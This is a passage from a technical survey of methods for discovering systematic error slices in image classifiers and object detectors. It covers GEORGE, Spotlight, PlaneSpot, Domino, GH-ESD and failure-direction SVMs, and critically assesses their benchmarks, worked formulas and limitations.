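Sohoni and colleagues built GEORGE on this idea. GEORGE takes the embeddings of one class at a time, reduces their number of dimensions with UMAP, which keeps neighbouring points close, and clusters them. Standard clustering often missed small groups, which tend to be the rare subtypes that the network handles worst, so GEORGE also splits the data into more clusters than seem necessary and discards the spurious ones. On four image datasets, accuracy on the worst cluster estimated accuracy on the worst true subtype better than overall accuracy did, with less than half the average error. GEORGE then uses the clusters to retrain the network, without anyone having to name them.

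Spotlight, the method of d'Eon and colleagues, searches directly for a region with a high loss. It gives each image *i*, with embedding *xᵢ* and loss *ℓᵢ*, a weight

*kᵢ* = max(1 − τ‖*xᵢ* − μ‖², 0),

which is 1 at the centre μ of the "spotlight" and falls to 0 at a distance set by τ. It then adjusts μ and τ to maximise the weighted average loss,

Σ *kᵢℓᵢ* / Σ *kᵢ*, subject to Σ *kᵢ* ≥ *S*.

Without the minimum size *S*, the spotlight would shrink to the single image with the highest loss. For images, the team set *S* to 2% of the dataset because smaller spotlights had no common theme and the largest were too broad. To find a second weakness, Spotlight reduces the losses of the images it has already covered and searches again.

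The team tried Spotlight on a network trained to predict the perceived gender of faces. The first five spotlights contained faces in profile, young children, shadowed or partly hidden faces, Black faces in poor light, and Asian faces. Spotlight had no access to labels for age or race, and the dataset had none for pose or shadow. GEORGE's worst clusters on the same network each mixed several camera angles and lighting conditions. On an ImageNet classifier, the spotlights grouped classes that the classifier confuses with one another, such as tools or breeds of dog. GEORGE can't find such groups because it only splits existing classes.

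The researchers judged these themes by looking at the images, and they found the results on 6,000 chest X-rays less convincing. Spotlight gathered films with a letter "R" at the side and films with very high contrast, but both patterns were about as easy to spot by looking through the individual images with the highest loss. None of the researchers was a radiologist, so they could not tell whether other spotlights had a medical theme.

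PlaneSpot, from Plumb and colleagues, reduces the embeddings of one class to a two-dimensional map, since clustering is generally easier in few dimensions. It adds a third coordinate, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight, and fits a Gaussian mixture model, which describes the points as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds. It ranks the resulting clusters by

error rate × number of errors.

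By this rule, a cluster with 10 errors among 20 images (0.5 × 10 = 5) ranks slightly above one with 30 errors among 200 (0.15 × 30 = 4.5). In the team's own tests on classifiers with planted weaknesses, PlaneSpot found more of the weaknesses on average than Spotlight or Domino. A developer can also inspect the map. The team found several known weaknesses of standard datasets this way, but many formed small or oddly shaped patches that a clustering algorithm would be unlikely to return.

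| Method | Embedding | How errors affect the grouping |
|---|---|---|
| GEORGE | The classifier's own, compressed with UMAP | Mostly indirectly, through the embedding |
| Spotlight | The classifier's own | It searches for the region with the highest loss |
| PlaneSpot | The classifier's own, reduced to two dimensions | Confidence is a third coordinate |
| Domino | CLIP's, reduced to 128 dimensions | Labels and predictions are part of the model |

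### Domino's mixture model

Unlike the other three, Domino uses a joint image-text embedding, which lets it produce descriptions automatically. It also takes the true label and the classifier's prediction as separate inputs, whereas Spotlight uses only the loss, which can be equally high for a car the classifier missed and a boat it mistook for a car.

Eyuboglu and colleagues assume that each image belongs to one of several hidden slices. Slice *j* has four properties:

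- a share of all images, P(*S* = *j*);
- a bell-shaped distribution of embeddings, P(*z* | *j*), with its own centre and its own spread in each dimension;
- a distribution of true labels, P(*y* | *j*), for instance 90% "car" and 10% "not car";
- a distribution of predictions, P(*ŷ* | *j*), for instance 20% "car" and 80% "not car".

Within a slice, the model treats embedding, label and prediction as independent of one another. Domino chooses the properties of all the slices to maximise the log-likelihood of the validation set,

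ℓ = Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(*S* = *j*) · P(*zᵢ* | *j*) · P(*yᵢ* | *j*)^γ · P(*ŷᵢ* | *j*)^γ.

It does this by expectation-maximisation, which alternates between estimating the probability that each image belongs to each slice and recalculating each slice's properties from the images likely to be in it.

The exponent γ sets the balance between coherence and error. An embedding has 128 coordinates, but there is only one label and one prediction, so with γ = 1 the embedding can easily dominate the grouping. The team had seen this problem when they appended the loss to the embedding and clustered the result. That method often failed to find the slices, probably because the other dimensions outweighed the loss. They therefore set γ to 10. If an image's prediction is twice as common in one slice as in another, that factor of 2 then counts as 2¹⁰, or about 1,000. A higher γ yields slices with more concentrated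 errors that may have less in common visually, and a lower γ does the opposite.

Domino fits 25 slices, many of which contain mostly correct answers. It ranks the slices by how far the distribution of predictions departs from the distribution of labels. In the car example above, the two distributions differ by 0.7 for "car" and by 0.7 for "not car", for a score of 1.4. A slice with equal numbers of missed cars and false alarms would score zero even if every answer in it were wrong. Domino makes such mixtures less likely by building each initial slice almost entirely from one cell of the confusion matrix, the table that sorts images by true label and predicted label.

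Users have to adjust the settings. In their demonstrations, Eyuboglu and colleagues used 60 slices with γ = 40 for the cars, and 30 slices with γ = 20 for a classifier of celebrity photos. They advise users to lower γ when the slices look incoherent and raise it when the slices contain too few errors. The choice depends largely on the user's judgement, because a developer who doesn't know the true weaknesses can't check which setting finds them.

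### How Domino names a slice

To describe a slice, Domino needs a list of candidate phrases. For ImageNet, the team put each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia into the template "a photo of [word]". For chest X-rays, they used text from radiologists' reports. Domino embeds all the candidates with the text half of the joint embedding and then takes three steps:

1. It averages the embeddings of the images in the slice, giving more weight to images that more probably belong to it.
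2. It subtracts the average embedding of the most common class in the slice.
3. It computes the dot product of the result with each phrase's embedding (multiplying matching coordinates and adding up the products) and returns the phrase with the highest value.

A made-up example with three coordinates shows why the subtraction matters. Suppose the coordinates stand for "vehicle", "interior" and "outdoors", although the coordinates of a real embedding have no such simple meanings. The average car photo is at (0.9, 0.1, 0.3), and the average photo in the slice is at (0.9, 0.4, 0.1). Subtracting the first from the second leaves (0, 0.3, −0.2).

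| Phrase | Embedding | Score before subtraction | Score after subtraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a car" | (1, 0, 0) | 0.90 | 0 |
| "a photo of a dashboard" | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 0.86 | 0.24 |
| "a photo of a road" | (0.6, 0, 0.8) | 0.62 | −0.16 |

Before the subtraction, the best match is "a photo of a car", which is true of every car and so doesn't explain the slice. After the subtraction, the best match is "a photo of a dashboard", because it describes what sets the slice apart from other cars.

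The procedure always returns a phrase from the list, even when the images in a slice have nothing in common. It also compares the slice with all cars, whether or not the classifier gets them right, so the phrase describes what is unusual about the slice, which may not be what makes it hard for the classifier.

### The benchmark of planted slices

Nobody knows all the weaknesses of an ordinary classifier, so nobody can count how many a method has missed. Eyuboglu and colleagues avoided this problem by creating weaknesses deliberately. In one demonstration, they trained a network to detect neckties, using celebrity photos selected so that neckties and eyeglasses had a correlation of 0.8. The network correctly ruled out a necktie for 99.1% of the people without one, but for only about half of the people who wore glasses and no tie. Domino found this group. The ten photos it placed there most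 confidently all showed a person with glasses and no tie, and the phrases it gave to describe the group matched.

The full benchmark repeats this in 1,235 settings: 984 with everyday photos, 221 with chest X-rays and 30 with recordings of brain activity. In each setting, the team planted a weakness with one of the three common causes: a rare subtype (1 to 10% of its class), a spurious correlation (of strength 0.2 to 0.8), or wrong labels (1 to 30% of a subtype's labels). They kept a setting only if the trained network was at least 10 percentage points less accurate on the planted slice. They scored methods by precision-at-10, which takes the ten images a method most confidently places in a slice and measures the share that belong to the planted slice.

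Domino found the planted slice in 36% of the settings, 12 points more than earlier methods, but still missed almost two thirds of the weaknesses that the team had deliberately created. The figure may somewhat understate its performance, because a trained network can have other, unplanned weaknesses, and a method gets no credit for finding them. To check this, the team also simulated classifiers whose errors outside the planted slice were random, and scores on these were often higher.

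No grouping algorithm was best for every kind of error. All of them used the same joint embeddings. For rare subtypes and wrong labels in photos, Domino's mixture model reached a precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next best. But for spurious correlations in photos, the much simpler method of sorting images into the cells of the confusion matrix did better than Domino.

A spurious correlation produces very regular errors. If a network has learned to predict a necktie from glasses, its false alarms will mostly be people with glasses and no tie, so the false-alarm cell of the confusion matrix is already close to the planted slice. Correlations are the most common type in the benchmark, with 706 of the 1,235 settings, and for these a developer should look at the confusion matrix before trying anything more elaborate. The matrix doesn't supply a name, but a developer could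 apply Domino's naming step to one of its cells.

The choice of embedding also mattered. For photos and trained networks, CLIP did as well as BiT, a large network trained on images alone, and both beat the classifier's own embedding by nearly 15 points. CLIP's advantage over BiT in this test was that its joint embedding could supply words. The classifier's own embedding came much closer to the other two on spurious correlations, probably because a network that relies on glasses has to represent them. d'Eon and colleagues had worried about networks that rely on spurious correlations. If a bird classifier relies on the background, its embedding may contain little about the bird, and a spotlight can't single out waterbirds on land. Domino can still separate them from landbirds in the same place because it also uses the label.

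For photos, Domino also ranked thousands of phrases as possible names for each slice. The planted slice's exact name, or a synonym, came first for 34.7% of the rare subtypes, 41.0% of the correlations and 39.0% of the slices with wrong labels, and was in the top ten for 57.4%, 55.4% and 48.7%, respectively. These rates are far better than chance, but a developer who relies on the first phrase will more often than not get one that doesn't match the planted name. The benchmark also doesn't test whether people draw the right conclusion from a slice, which Johnson and colleagues later examined in a user study.

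### From word lists to written descriptions

A list of single words can't express "a bicycle partly hidden by a person". Later methods use richer descriptions, and not all of them rely on language models. Konforti and colleagues cluster errors by a network's own predictions of named concepts, so the concepts already have names. In *Leveraging Neurosymbolic AI for Slice Discovery*, Collevati, Eiter and Higuera describe slices with logical rules. They convert each image into a list of its objects and their properties, then use inductive logic programming to search for a rule that covers the misclassified images and excludes the correctly classified ones. In a test on rendered vehicles, they made "utility bikes" rare in training so that a network would confuse them with mountain bikes. Anyone can check the resulting rules image by image, but the rules can include only the properties in the list.

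Radiologists write a report on each X-ray, which provides another source of words for describing errors. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* extends Domino to use these reports. It embeds the image, report and technical metadata with one medical image-text model, concatenates the three embeddings, and fits Domino's mixture model to the result. It then describes the error slice, without a language model, by finding words that are more distinctive of its reports than of those for correctly classified images of the same class. This is a better comparison than Domino's because it contrasts failures with successes. To check a word, the framework measures whether its embedding is closer to the images in the error slice than to the correctly classified ones.

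The team planted three failures in classifiers trained on chest X-rays: a spurious link between medical devices and the absence of a collapsed lung, a shortage of side-view films of enlarged hearts, and wrong labels on frontal films. They repeated each experiment 100 times with different samples. The table shows the average precision-at-10 for some of the embeddings. The last row gives the share of all misclassified films, ungrouped, that had the planted property.

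| Embedding | Spurious link | Rare view | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image only | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| Metadata only | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| All errors, ungrouped | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The highest score, 0.909, is less impressive than it looks because the metadata in the method's input already recorded whether a film was a side view. A developer with that field could have compared accuracy by view. The scores also overstate how well the grouping works. For each run, the team reported the best of up to five slices, which they could identify only because they knew what they had planted. Even with that advantage, half of the embeddings did no better than the ungrouped errors when the problem was wrong labels.

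The words were more consistent than the slices. "Tube" and "line" emerged for the devices, and "lateral" for the side views. "Portable" consistently stood out for the wrong labels on frontal films. Portable machines take frontal films, so the word is a clue to the planted property, but a developer who took it literally would blame the machine. The similarity check can't rule out this mistake, because it tests whether a word fits the images, not whether the classifier does worse on new images that the word describes.

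*Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to write the cluster descriptions. Its pipeline, developed for testing military image classifiers, subtracts the class average from every embedding before clustering, whereas Domino subtracts it only when naming clusters. This is meant to remove the main object and leave its surroundings, so that photos of different dog breeds in the snow are grouped together. For each cluster, GPT-5 mini receives a collage of ten images and lists five things they have in common, starting with the most important.

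The team first tried this on a classifier of 93 dog breeds that was 90% accurate. Of the 887 test photos, 469 (53%) did not fall into any cluster. The rest formed nine clusters with themes such as puppies, snow, and dogs lying on furniture. The leading words described the clusters fairly accurately. The team checked them by hand and found that they applied to between 79% and 100% of the photos in a cluster.

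The clusters revealed little about errors, though. Accuracy was between 86% and 96% in eight of them and 71% in the ninth, which GPT-5 mini described as having cluttered backgrounds, blur and varied lighting. That ninth cluster has only 14 photos, four of which were misclassified. A classifier with 90% accuracy would make at least four errors on 14 randomly chosen photos about 4% of the time, so one such result among nine clusters is weak evidence of a real problem.

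In a second test, the team damaged every photo with artificial snow, rain, motion blur, black bars or a blacked-out area, which cut the classifier's accuracy to 38%. The pipeline sorted the photos into three clusters, largely by type of damage, with descriptions such as "vertical occlusion" for the bars. It also described one cluster as "indoor", although many of its photos were not indoor scenes. Because every photo was damaged, the test shows that the pipeline can tell kinds of damage apart, but not that it can find a few damaged photos among many normal ones.

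The pipeline worked less well on military vehicles. It grouped 289 images cut out of three videos from Ukraine into six clusters that largely matched the videos. The classifier correctly labeled only 44% of the images in one cluster, which consisted almost entirely of low-quality footage from a single video. GPT-5 mini described this cluster as "silhouette, color, angle, background, lighting" and did not mention the poor quality. The pipeline had found a serious weakness, but the description was no help in identifying it, and a developer could have found it by comparing accuracy across the videos. The team suspects that the vehicles' surroundings vary too little. If most photos of a tank show the same snowy road, the class average includes the road, and subtracting that average removes part of what the method is meant to detect.

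### Hypotheses for object detectors

An object detector draws a box around each object in a picture and labels it, so one picture can contain both correct answers and errors. A method that marks the whole picture as wrong loses track of where the error is. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *GH-ESD*, a method first called SliceLens, address this by reversing the order of the recipe. They write the descriptions first and then look for objects that match:

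1. A language model receives a short description of the task and lists conditions likely to cause errors, such as a bicycle lying on the ground. It also proposes further conditions based on captions of regions in the actual images.
2. A vision-language model looks at each object, marked by its box, and answers whether the condition applies. The method compares the model's internal scores for "yes" and "no" to get a number *c* between 0 and 1.
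3. The method keeps the objects with *c* above 0.5, sorts them by *c*, and fits a straight line of error against *c* in a sliding window. It accepts the hypothesis if the steepest slope exceeds 0.2.

The last step assumes that if a condition causes errors, they should become more frequent the more clearly it applies. For example, it accepted trash containers that resemble trucks and rejected very distant cars because errors on them followed no consistent trend. Domino and the pipeline of Alblas and colleagues don't test their descriptions against the classifier's errors in this way. But the test is lenient, because a window can contain as few as five objects, and with many windows, one may show a steep slope by chance. It also improved the balance of correct and missed hypotheses by only 3.7% on average over a simple threshold on the error rate. A stricter variant based on rank correlation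 did about equally well.

To evaluate the method, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark from more than 12,000 images. Three researchers studied the errors of four detectors and defined 21 kinds of failure, plus another 21 for a model that outlines objects. Annotators then spent 1,500 hours matching errors to these definitions. On the detection part of the benchmark, GH-ESD had a precision-at-10 of 0.73. HiBug2, which tags each object with attributes and searches for combinations with many errors, reached 0.63, and an adapted method that clusters embeddings of whole images reached 0.28.

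Two features of the evaluation favour GH-ESD. The team replaced every prediction outside the defined slices with the correct answer, which left few stray errors that could produce a trend by chance for a wrong hypothesis. They also used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had helped write GH-ESD's hypotheses, to judge whether each method's hypotheses matched a real slice. The match rate was 74% for GH-ESD's 102 hypotheses and 36% for HiBug2's 3,666.

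GH-ESD also did well on ordinary classification. On NICO++, a set of photos with planted links between objects and settings, it scored 0.64 to 0.69, compared with 0.24 to 0.27 for Domino and 0.32 to 0.54 for LADDER, another method that uses language models. On Waterbirds, the standard test with land and water backgrounds, GH-ESD and Domino both scored a perfect 1.00.

The team also tested the two sources of hypotheses separately. The conditions that the language model listed from the task description alone had a precision-at-10 of 0.62, and those drawn from the images had 0.21. Most of the method's success therefore came from a list of likely failures written before anyone had looked at the data. The case for grouping real errors includes the claim that developers cannot write such a list well. Adding the conditions from the images raised the score to 0.73, so the images revealed some failures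 that the list had missed.

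## The case for one direction of failure per class

A clustering method can draw a boundary around almost any set of errors, so some of the groups it returns have nothing in common. The failure-direction method of Jain and colleagues guards against this by allowing only a flat boundary. Suppose a network classifies faces as old or young, and it fails on old women because most old people in its training photos were men. These mistakes share a feature, so in a good embedding a single hyperplane should separate most of them from the faces the network classified correctly. If the mistakes have many unrelated causes, no hyperplane will separate them well, so a poor fit is a sign that the mistakes may not share one cause.

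### From mistakes to a direction

The method needs a trained classifier and a labelled validation set. For each class, it takes four steps:

1. Run the classifier on the validation images of the class. Mark each image +1 if the answer is right and −1 if it is wrong.
2. Embed the images with CLIP, standardise each coordinate using the mean and standard deviation of the training images, and scale every embedding to length 1.
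3. Train a linear support vector machine (SVM) to predict the mark from the embedding.
4. Take the normal vector *w* of the SVM's boundary.

An SVM is a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin on either side. It chooses *w* and the offset *b* to minimise

½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σᵢ max(0, 1 − *yᵢ*(*w* · *xᵢ* + *b*)),

where *xᵢ* is the embedding of image *i* and *yᵢ* is its mark. The first term is small when the margin is wide. The second penalises images that lie on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it, and *C* sets the balance between the two.

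The decision value, *w* · *x* + *b*, is proportional to an image's signed distance from the boundary, and images with the most negative values are the hardest. The vector *w* therefore points towards images that the classifier gets right, and the failure direction is −*w*. The paper reverses this sign in its formula for choosing the hard caption and in its account of generating hard images, so anyone who implements the method should check the sign on a few known errors.

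Errors are usually rare. If a classifier is 90% accurate, an SVM that predicts "right" for every image is also 90% accurate, even though it can't tell errors from correct answers. Jain and colleagues therefore give errors and correct answers equal weight in training. They score the SVM by balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of errors and of correct answers it recognises, on which guessing gives 50%. They use two-fold cross-validation, training on one half of the validation set, testing on the other, and then swapping.

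The method uses the resulting cross-validation score to measure how strong a failure is. The score is slightly too high because the team also uses it to choose *C*. A low score doesn't prove that a class has no weakness, since CLIP may not represent the relevant property, or several weaknesses may not fit on one side of a hyperplane.

### Scoring a caption

Since CLIP also embeds phrases, the same direction can rank captions. Each class has a reference caption *r* that fits all its images, such as "a photo of a cat", and a list of more specific captions *c*, such as "a photo of a white cat on the grass". The score of a caption is

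*s*(*c*) = *w* · (*c* − *r*) / ‖*c* − *r*‖.

The method also adds the offset *b*, which doesn't change the ranking because it is the same for every caption. The caption with the most negative score describes the hard images, and the one with the most positive score describes the easy ones.

In two dimensions, let the reference be (1, 0), the caption (0.8, 0.6) and *w* = (0.1, −0.995). The difference between caption and reference is (−0.2, 0.6), which has length 0.632. Dividing by the length gives (−0.316, 0.949), and the score is

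(−0.316 × 0.1) + (0.949 × −0.995) ≈ −0.98.

The lowest possible score is −1, so this caption describes something hard to classify. A caption at (0.8, −0.6) would score about +0.91. Unlike Domino, the method doesn't need a cluster of images to describe.

CLIP places images and phrases in separate regions of its space, so a boundary trained on images may not apply to phrases. Zhang, HaoChen and colleagues (2023) measured the gap between these regions in *Diagnosing and Rectifying Vision Models using Language*. On a collection of captioned photos, the gap between a class's average image and its average caption pointed in nearly the same direction for every class, with an average cosine similarity of 0.94 to the overall gap. A constant gap cancels out in *c* − *r*, because both are phrases. For individual pairs of image and caption, however, the similarity was only 0.70, so the cancellation is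 less exact for any particular phrase. In the PUG renderings, a change of background also moved the image and caption embeddings in quite different directions. The top-ranked caption can therefore still be a loose fit.

### Turning the direction into pictures

Some image generators take a CLIP embedding as their prompt. With such a generator, Jain and colleagues can turn the direction into pictures without a caption list. They start at the reference caption and rotate part of the way towards *v*, the failure direction scaled to length 1:

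*z* = [sin((1 − α)θ) *r* + sin(αθ) *v*] / sin θ,

where θ is the angle between *r* and *v*. They usually set α to 0.1. In the two-dimensional example, *v* is (−0.1, 0.995) and θ is about 96°, so the prompt turns by 9.6° and ends up at about (0.99, 0.17). Rotating towards *w* instead gives easy images.

They tried this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. Rotating "a photo of a cat" in the hard direction produced white cats on grass, which matched the hard caption. On 100 generated images per class, the classifier did worst on the hard images and best on the easy ones, with images from the plain reference caption in between. The easy images serve as a control, because if rotating the prompt merely spoiled the pictures, the easy images should also have been harder than the plain ones.

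### Weaknesses planted on purpose

The team first tested the method on weaknesses they had created. To train a classifier to tell old faces from young ones, they selected photos from CelebA, a large collection of celebrity faces, with four old men for every old woman and four young women for every young man. Old women and young men made up 33% of the test images but 89% of the images the SVMs flagged as errors.

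The decision values also picked out these two groups more consistently than either the classifier's own confidence or Domino did. But the team ran Domino with only two slices instead of its usual 25.

The captions identified gender too, though not cleanly. For the class "old", the top hard caption was "a photo of a young woman who has an oval face". Everyone in that class is labelled old, so "young" can't be literally true of the hard images. Presumably the network also struggles with old people who look young, and the SVM combined this with gender in one direction. Gender was easy to find because two thirds of the 297 captions, each combining an adjective, a noun and a phrase about the face, contained "man" or "woman".

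The validation set in this test had equal numbers of all four groups, but a developer who doesn't know the weakness can't balance the groups this way. The team therefore repeated the test with the same four-to-one imbalance in the validation set. The SVMs had fewer examples of the hard groups to learn from but still found the link with gender. The link also appeared in the unaltered CelebA data, where women made up 39.5% of the old faces but 55.0% of the classifier's errors on those faces. The cross-validation score rose as the team increased the imbalance in the training set from one-to-one to eight-to-one.

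Another test used CIFAR-100, which has 20 broad classes with five subclasses each. The team removed 75% of one subclass's training images from each class, for example beavers from the aquatic mammals. The candidate captions were the names of the five subclasses. The name of the reduced subclass ranked first for 80% of the classes and in the top two for 95%, compared with 20% and 40% for guessing. The team had chosen the subclasses on which an earlier model already did worst, which made the weakness easier to find than one in a random subclass.

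A test with noisy images shows the limits of looking at only the most extreme examples. The team added noise to a tenth of ImageNet's training images and half of its test images. Accuracy was 48.9% on the whole test set and 43.0% on the noisy images. The SVMs were more reliable than the classifier's confidence at ranking noisy images as hard. But some of the hardest photos of the tench, a freshwater fish, were not noisy. The team suspects that some were hard because the fish was in an odd position.

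### Weaknesses nobody planted

Ordinary datasets have no list of true weaknesses to check against. For CIFAR-10, the team trained a classifier on a fifth of the images so that it would make enough errors to study. The method identified black dogs and white cats on grass as hard, and brown cats and white or brown dogs indoors as easy. On ImageNet, the team found that the colour of a red wolf's coat and the presence of a person holding the tench mattered.

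To check these findings, Jain and colleagues took the test images whose CLIP embeddings were closest to each caption. On average, the classifier was less accurate on the images closest to the hard captions than on those closest to the easy ones. The test is fair in that it used real labels and images that the SVMs had not seen, but CLIP also defined the groups. The team displayed examples that looked right but did not count how many of the images near "a photo of a white cat on grass" showed a white cat on grass. The check shows that the classifier is less accurate in that region of CLIP's space, but it is weaker evidence that the phrase describes the region.

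The hard captions found for a ResNet-18 on ImageNet also identified hard images for a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, almost as well as captions derived from those networks. This makes it unlikely that the weaknesses are an accident of one training run. It also suggests that the method mostly finds images that are hard for any network trained on the same data, rather than images that are hard only for the network being tested.

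For chest X-rays from ChestX-ray14, the team used no captions. They studied films labelled as free of effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. The films that the SVM ranked as hardest looked blurrier and less bright than usual, which led the team to compare them with the recorded position of the patient:

| Films labelled "no effusion" | Share taken front to back |
|---|---|
| All | 38.2% |
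| Misclassified by the network | 55.4% |
| Flagged by the SVM | 59.8% |

The table and the network's overall error rate of 12.6% on these films imply an error rate of about 18% on films taken front to back and 9% on the others. That is a substantial weakness, although position may be a proxy for illness, since patients must be able to stand for the other view.

The SVM flagged 28.1% of the films, more than twice as many as the network got wrong, and the flagged films were only slightly more uniform than the misclassified ones. A developer who compared error rates by recorded position would have found the same pattern. The SVM helped by sorting the films so that a person could notice what many had in common.

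### CLIP or the model's own embedding

Sohoni and colleagues had argued that a network's own embedding must separate the images it handles well from those it handles badly. Jain and colleagues tested their own method on CelebA with embeddings from CLIP, an Inception network trained on ImageNet, and the classifier under test. Inception did only slightly worse than CLIP, but its embedding can't be used to rank captions. With the classifier's own embedding, the ranking was close to sorting images by confidence.

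The classifier's own embedding failed completely on the training images, where the SVM predicted that the classifier was right about every one. This was accurate, because the network had fitted its training set perfectly, probably by memorising the few old women in it, so their embeddings look like those of easy images. Old women in new photos have different embeddings, so an SVM trained on validation images can't pick out the old women in the training set, and a repair that gives extra weight to hard training images has no images to upweight. Sohoni's argument still holds wherever the network makes errors, but a network that has memorised its training set makes none on those images.

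Most later work also uses an outside embedding, and *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) calls this generally accepted practice. However, *From What to How* (2025) examined the internal components of a CLIP model and found 57 failure modes involving spurious correlations and 76 involving words with several meanings. A method that uses CLIP to find and name another network's failures can inherit these weaknesses.

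*HiBug2* (2025) objects that embeddings like CLIP's are entangled, which makes it hard to group images by the attributes that matter for a task. In *PRIME*, Rezaei, Saberi and colleagues (2023) measured this using pairs of CelebA photos that shared at least five labelled attributes. In 34% of comparisons, such a pair was farther apart in CLIP's space than two random photos. If the shared attributes made no difference, the figure would be 50%.

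Rezaei and colleagues take this as evidence against both clusters and directions, but it is stronger evidence against clusters. Photos of two old women may be far apart because the lighting, pose and clothing differ, so a clustering method may separate them. A linear classifier can ignore those differences and put both photos on the same side of the boundary.

### Three repairs

Jain and colleagues tested three ways to use the SVMs to improve a classifier. In one, they added training images from an outside pool, choosing the 100 images per broad class with the most negative decision values. On CIFAR-100, this raised overall accuracy from 69.6% to 72.0%, compared with 71.6% when they chose images by low confidence and 71.2% when they chose at random. Adding random images therefore produced two thirds of the overall gain. On the underrepresented subclasses, choosing images with the SVM helped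 more than either alternative.

If there is no outside pool, a developer can retrain the classifier and count the flagged training images twice. The team compared this with doubling the weight of every old woman and young man, using the dataset's own labels:

| CelebA test accuracy | Original | SVM's flags doubled | True groups doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young men | 56.8% | 59.0% | 60.0% |
| Old women | 54.2% | 56.8% | 56.9% |
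| Young women | 91.5% | 90.3% | 89.6% |
| Old men | 90.4% | 90.1% | 87.2% |
| All | 79.5% | 79.6% | 79.7% |

The SVM's flags were nearly as useful as the true labels, so the detection worked well here. But doubling the weights was too weak a remedy. Even with the true labels, it improved the hard groups by only about three points and left them roughly 30 points behind the others.

The third repair is the only one that uses the caption. For each CIFAR-10 class, the team entered the hard caption into Stable Diffusion, generated 100 images, added them to the training set and retrained the classifier's last layer. Accuracy on the hard group rose more than with 100 generic images from the reference caption. Images from the easy caption didn't help the easy group more than generic images did, so matching images to a group seems to help mainly where the classifier is weak. Overall accuracy, however,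 fell from 79.1% to 77.8% with the hard-caption images and to 78.4% with the generic ones.

The hard group in this test was again the test images that CLIP scored as closest to the hard caption. The same caption was used both to generate the new training images and to select the test images for measuring their benefit. The gain on those test images is real, because they are real photos with real labels, but nobody measured it on photos that a person had identified as white cats on grass.

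### The limits of a caption list

The method can only return a caption that someone has put on the list. For cats, the CIFAR-10 list had 99 captions that combined colours with settings. If the classifier failed on cats with their eyes closed, the method would still return the best-scoring colour and setting. ImageNet has too many classes for individual lists, so the team grouped them under 37 general terms such as "fish" and wrote phrases for each. Rezaei and colleagues point out that this work has to be repeated for each dataset. The failure-direction method still did slightly better than PRIME on CelebA by their CLIP-based measures of how well a description fits its images, and they attribute this to the failure-direction method's detailed list.

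An open vocabulary has its own problems. When Rezaei and colleagues ran Domino on photos of foxes, its descriptions included "a photo of the titanic sinking". Bias-to-Text, the method of *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (2023), takes a middle course and extracts keywords from automatic captions of the misclassified images. It scores a keyword *a* by

similarity(*a*, wrong images) − similarity(*a*, correct images).

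If the similarity to a group is the average over its images, this score equals the dot product of *a* with the vector from the average correctly classified image to the average misclassified one. Bias-to-Text therefore also ranks words along one direction per class, but finds that direction more simply.

*Clarify* (2024) reports that Bias-to-Text outperformed the failure-direction method and Domino at discovering biases. The comparison was uneven because Bias-to-Text sorted the images by prompting CLIP with the group's name, such as "man", while the failure-direction method's SVMs used only the classifier's mistakes and Domino again had only two slices. *Clarify* also shows that keywords can be unreliable, since the top keyword for ImageNet's "spotlight" class, "street lamp", applied to only one image.

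### Classes with several weaknesses

Jain and colleagues acknowledge that a class may have several important failure modes and that their method finds only the most prominent one. How much this limitation matters depends on how the failure modes combine.

PRIME provides examples because it works in the opposite order, first tagging every image with words and then searching for combinations of tags on which accuracy is low. One classifier was right on 86% of apes overall, and on 70%, 69% and 73% of those tagged "hang", "branch" and "black", respectively. It was right on 41% of apes with all three tags. The three separate losses add up to about 46 points, close to the 45 points lost when all three tags occur together. A linear score adds up contributions in the same way, so one direction could capture the combination.

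The same classifier was right on 82% of fox photos, but on only 48% of those in dry grass and 35% of those in a zoo with something white in view. One direction could rank both kinds of photo as hard but couldn't distinguish between them, and a single caption would describe at most one kind. The method would do even worse if a classifier failed on both very dark and very bright photos, because the errors would lie at both ends of one feature with the correct answers in the middle, and no flat boundary could separate the two.

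*FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) tested the method on NICO++, where each class had five settings in which a planted correlation failed. The method's precision-at-10 was 0.19, somewhat below Domino's scores and far below the 0.56 to 0.62 that *FACTS* reported for its own method. But the measure caps this method at 0.20, because it returns one list of images per class and each image belongs to only one setting. Even if all ten top images come from weak settings, their shares across the five settings add up to 1 and average 0.20. The low score therefore reflects the restriction to one list and is almost no evidence about whether the direction itself was good.

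Their other two tests had at most one weak group per class, so this cap didn't apply. The failure-direction method scored 0.9 on Waterbirds and 0.7 on a CelebA hair-colour task, while Domino scored 1.0 and 0.9. Jain and colleagues found the opposite order on their age task, so neither method is clearly better at finding a single weakness. The GH-ESD comparison by Zhang and colleagues lists exactly the same figures for the failure-direction method as Yenamandra's team. This suggests that Zhang and colleagues copied the figures, so they should not count as a second, independent result.

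Even a single planted weakness can contain several separate weaknesses. Konforti and colleagues note that the blond men in CelebA, usually treated as one hard group, may include subgroups such as young men and men with rosy cheeks. They prefer methods that return smaller, more uniform slices.

Other researchers have also used directions, but extracted more of them. Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Leveraging generative models to characterize the failure conditions of image classifiers*, used StyleGAN2, an image generator controlled by a long list of numbers, each of which tends to affect one visual attribute. They computed how much a small change to each number would lower the classifier's score for the true class, on average across many generated images. They then changed the most influential numbers one at a time until the score fell to 0.5.

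On handwritten digits, the ten most influential directions included ones that added noise, distorted shapes, made strokes fainter and hid parts of digits. The team could see what each direction did by looking at the pictures, so they needed no captions. But they have shown this only for digits, and the method requires a good generator for the images and access to the classifier's weights.

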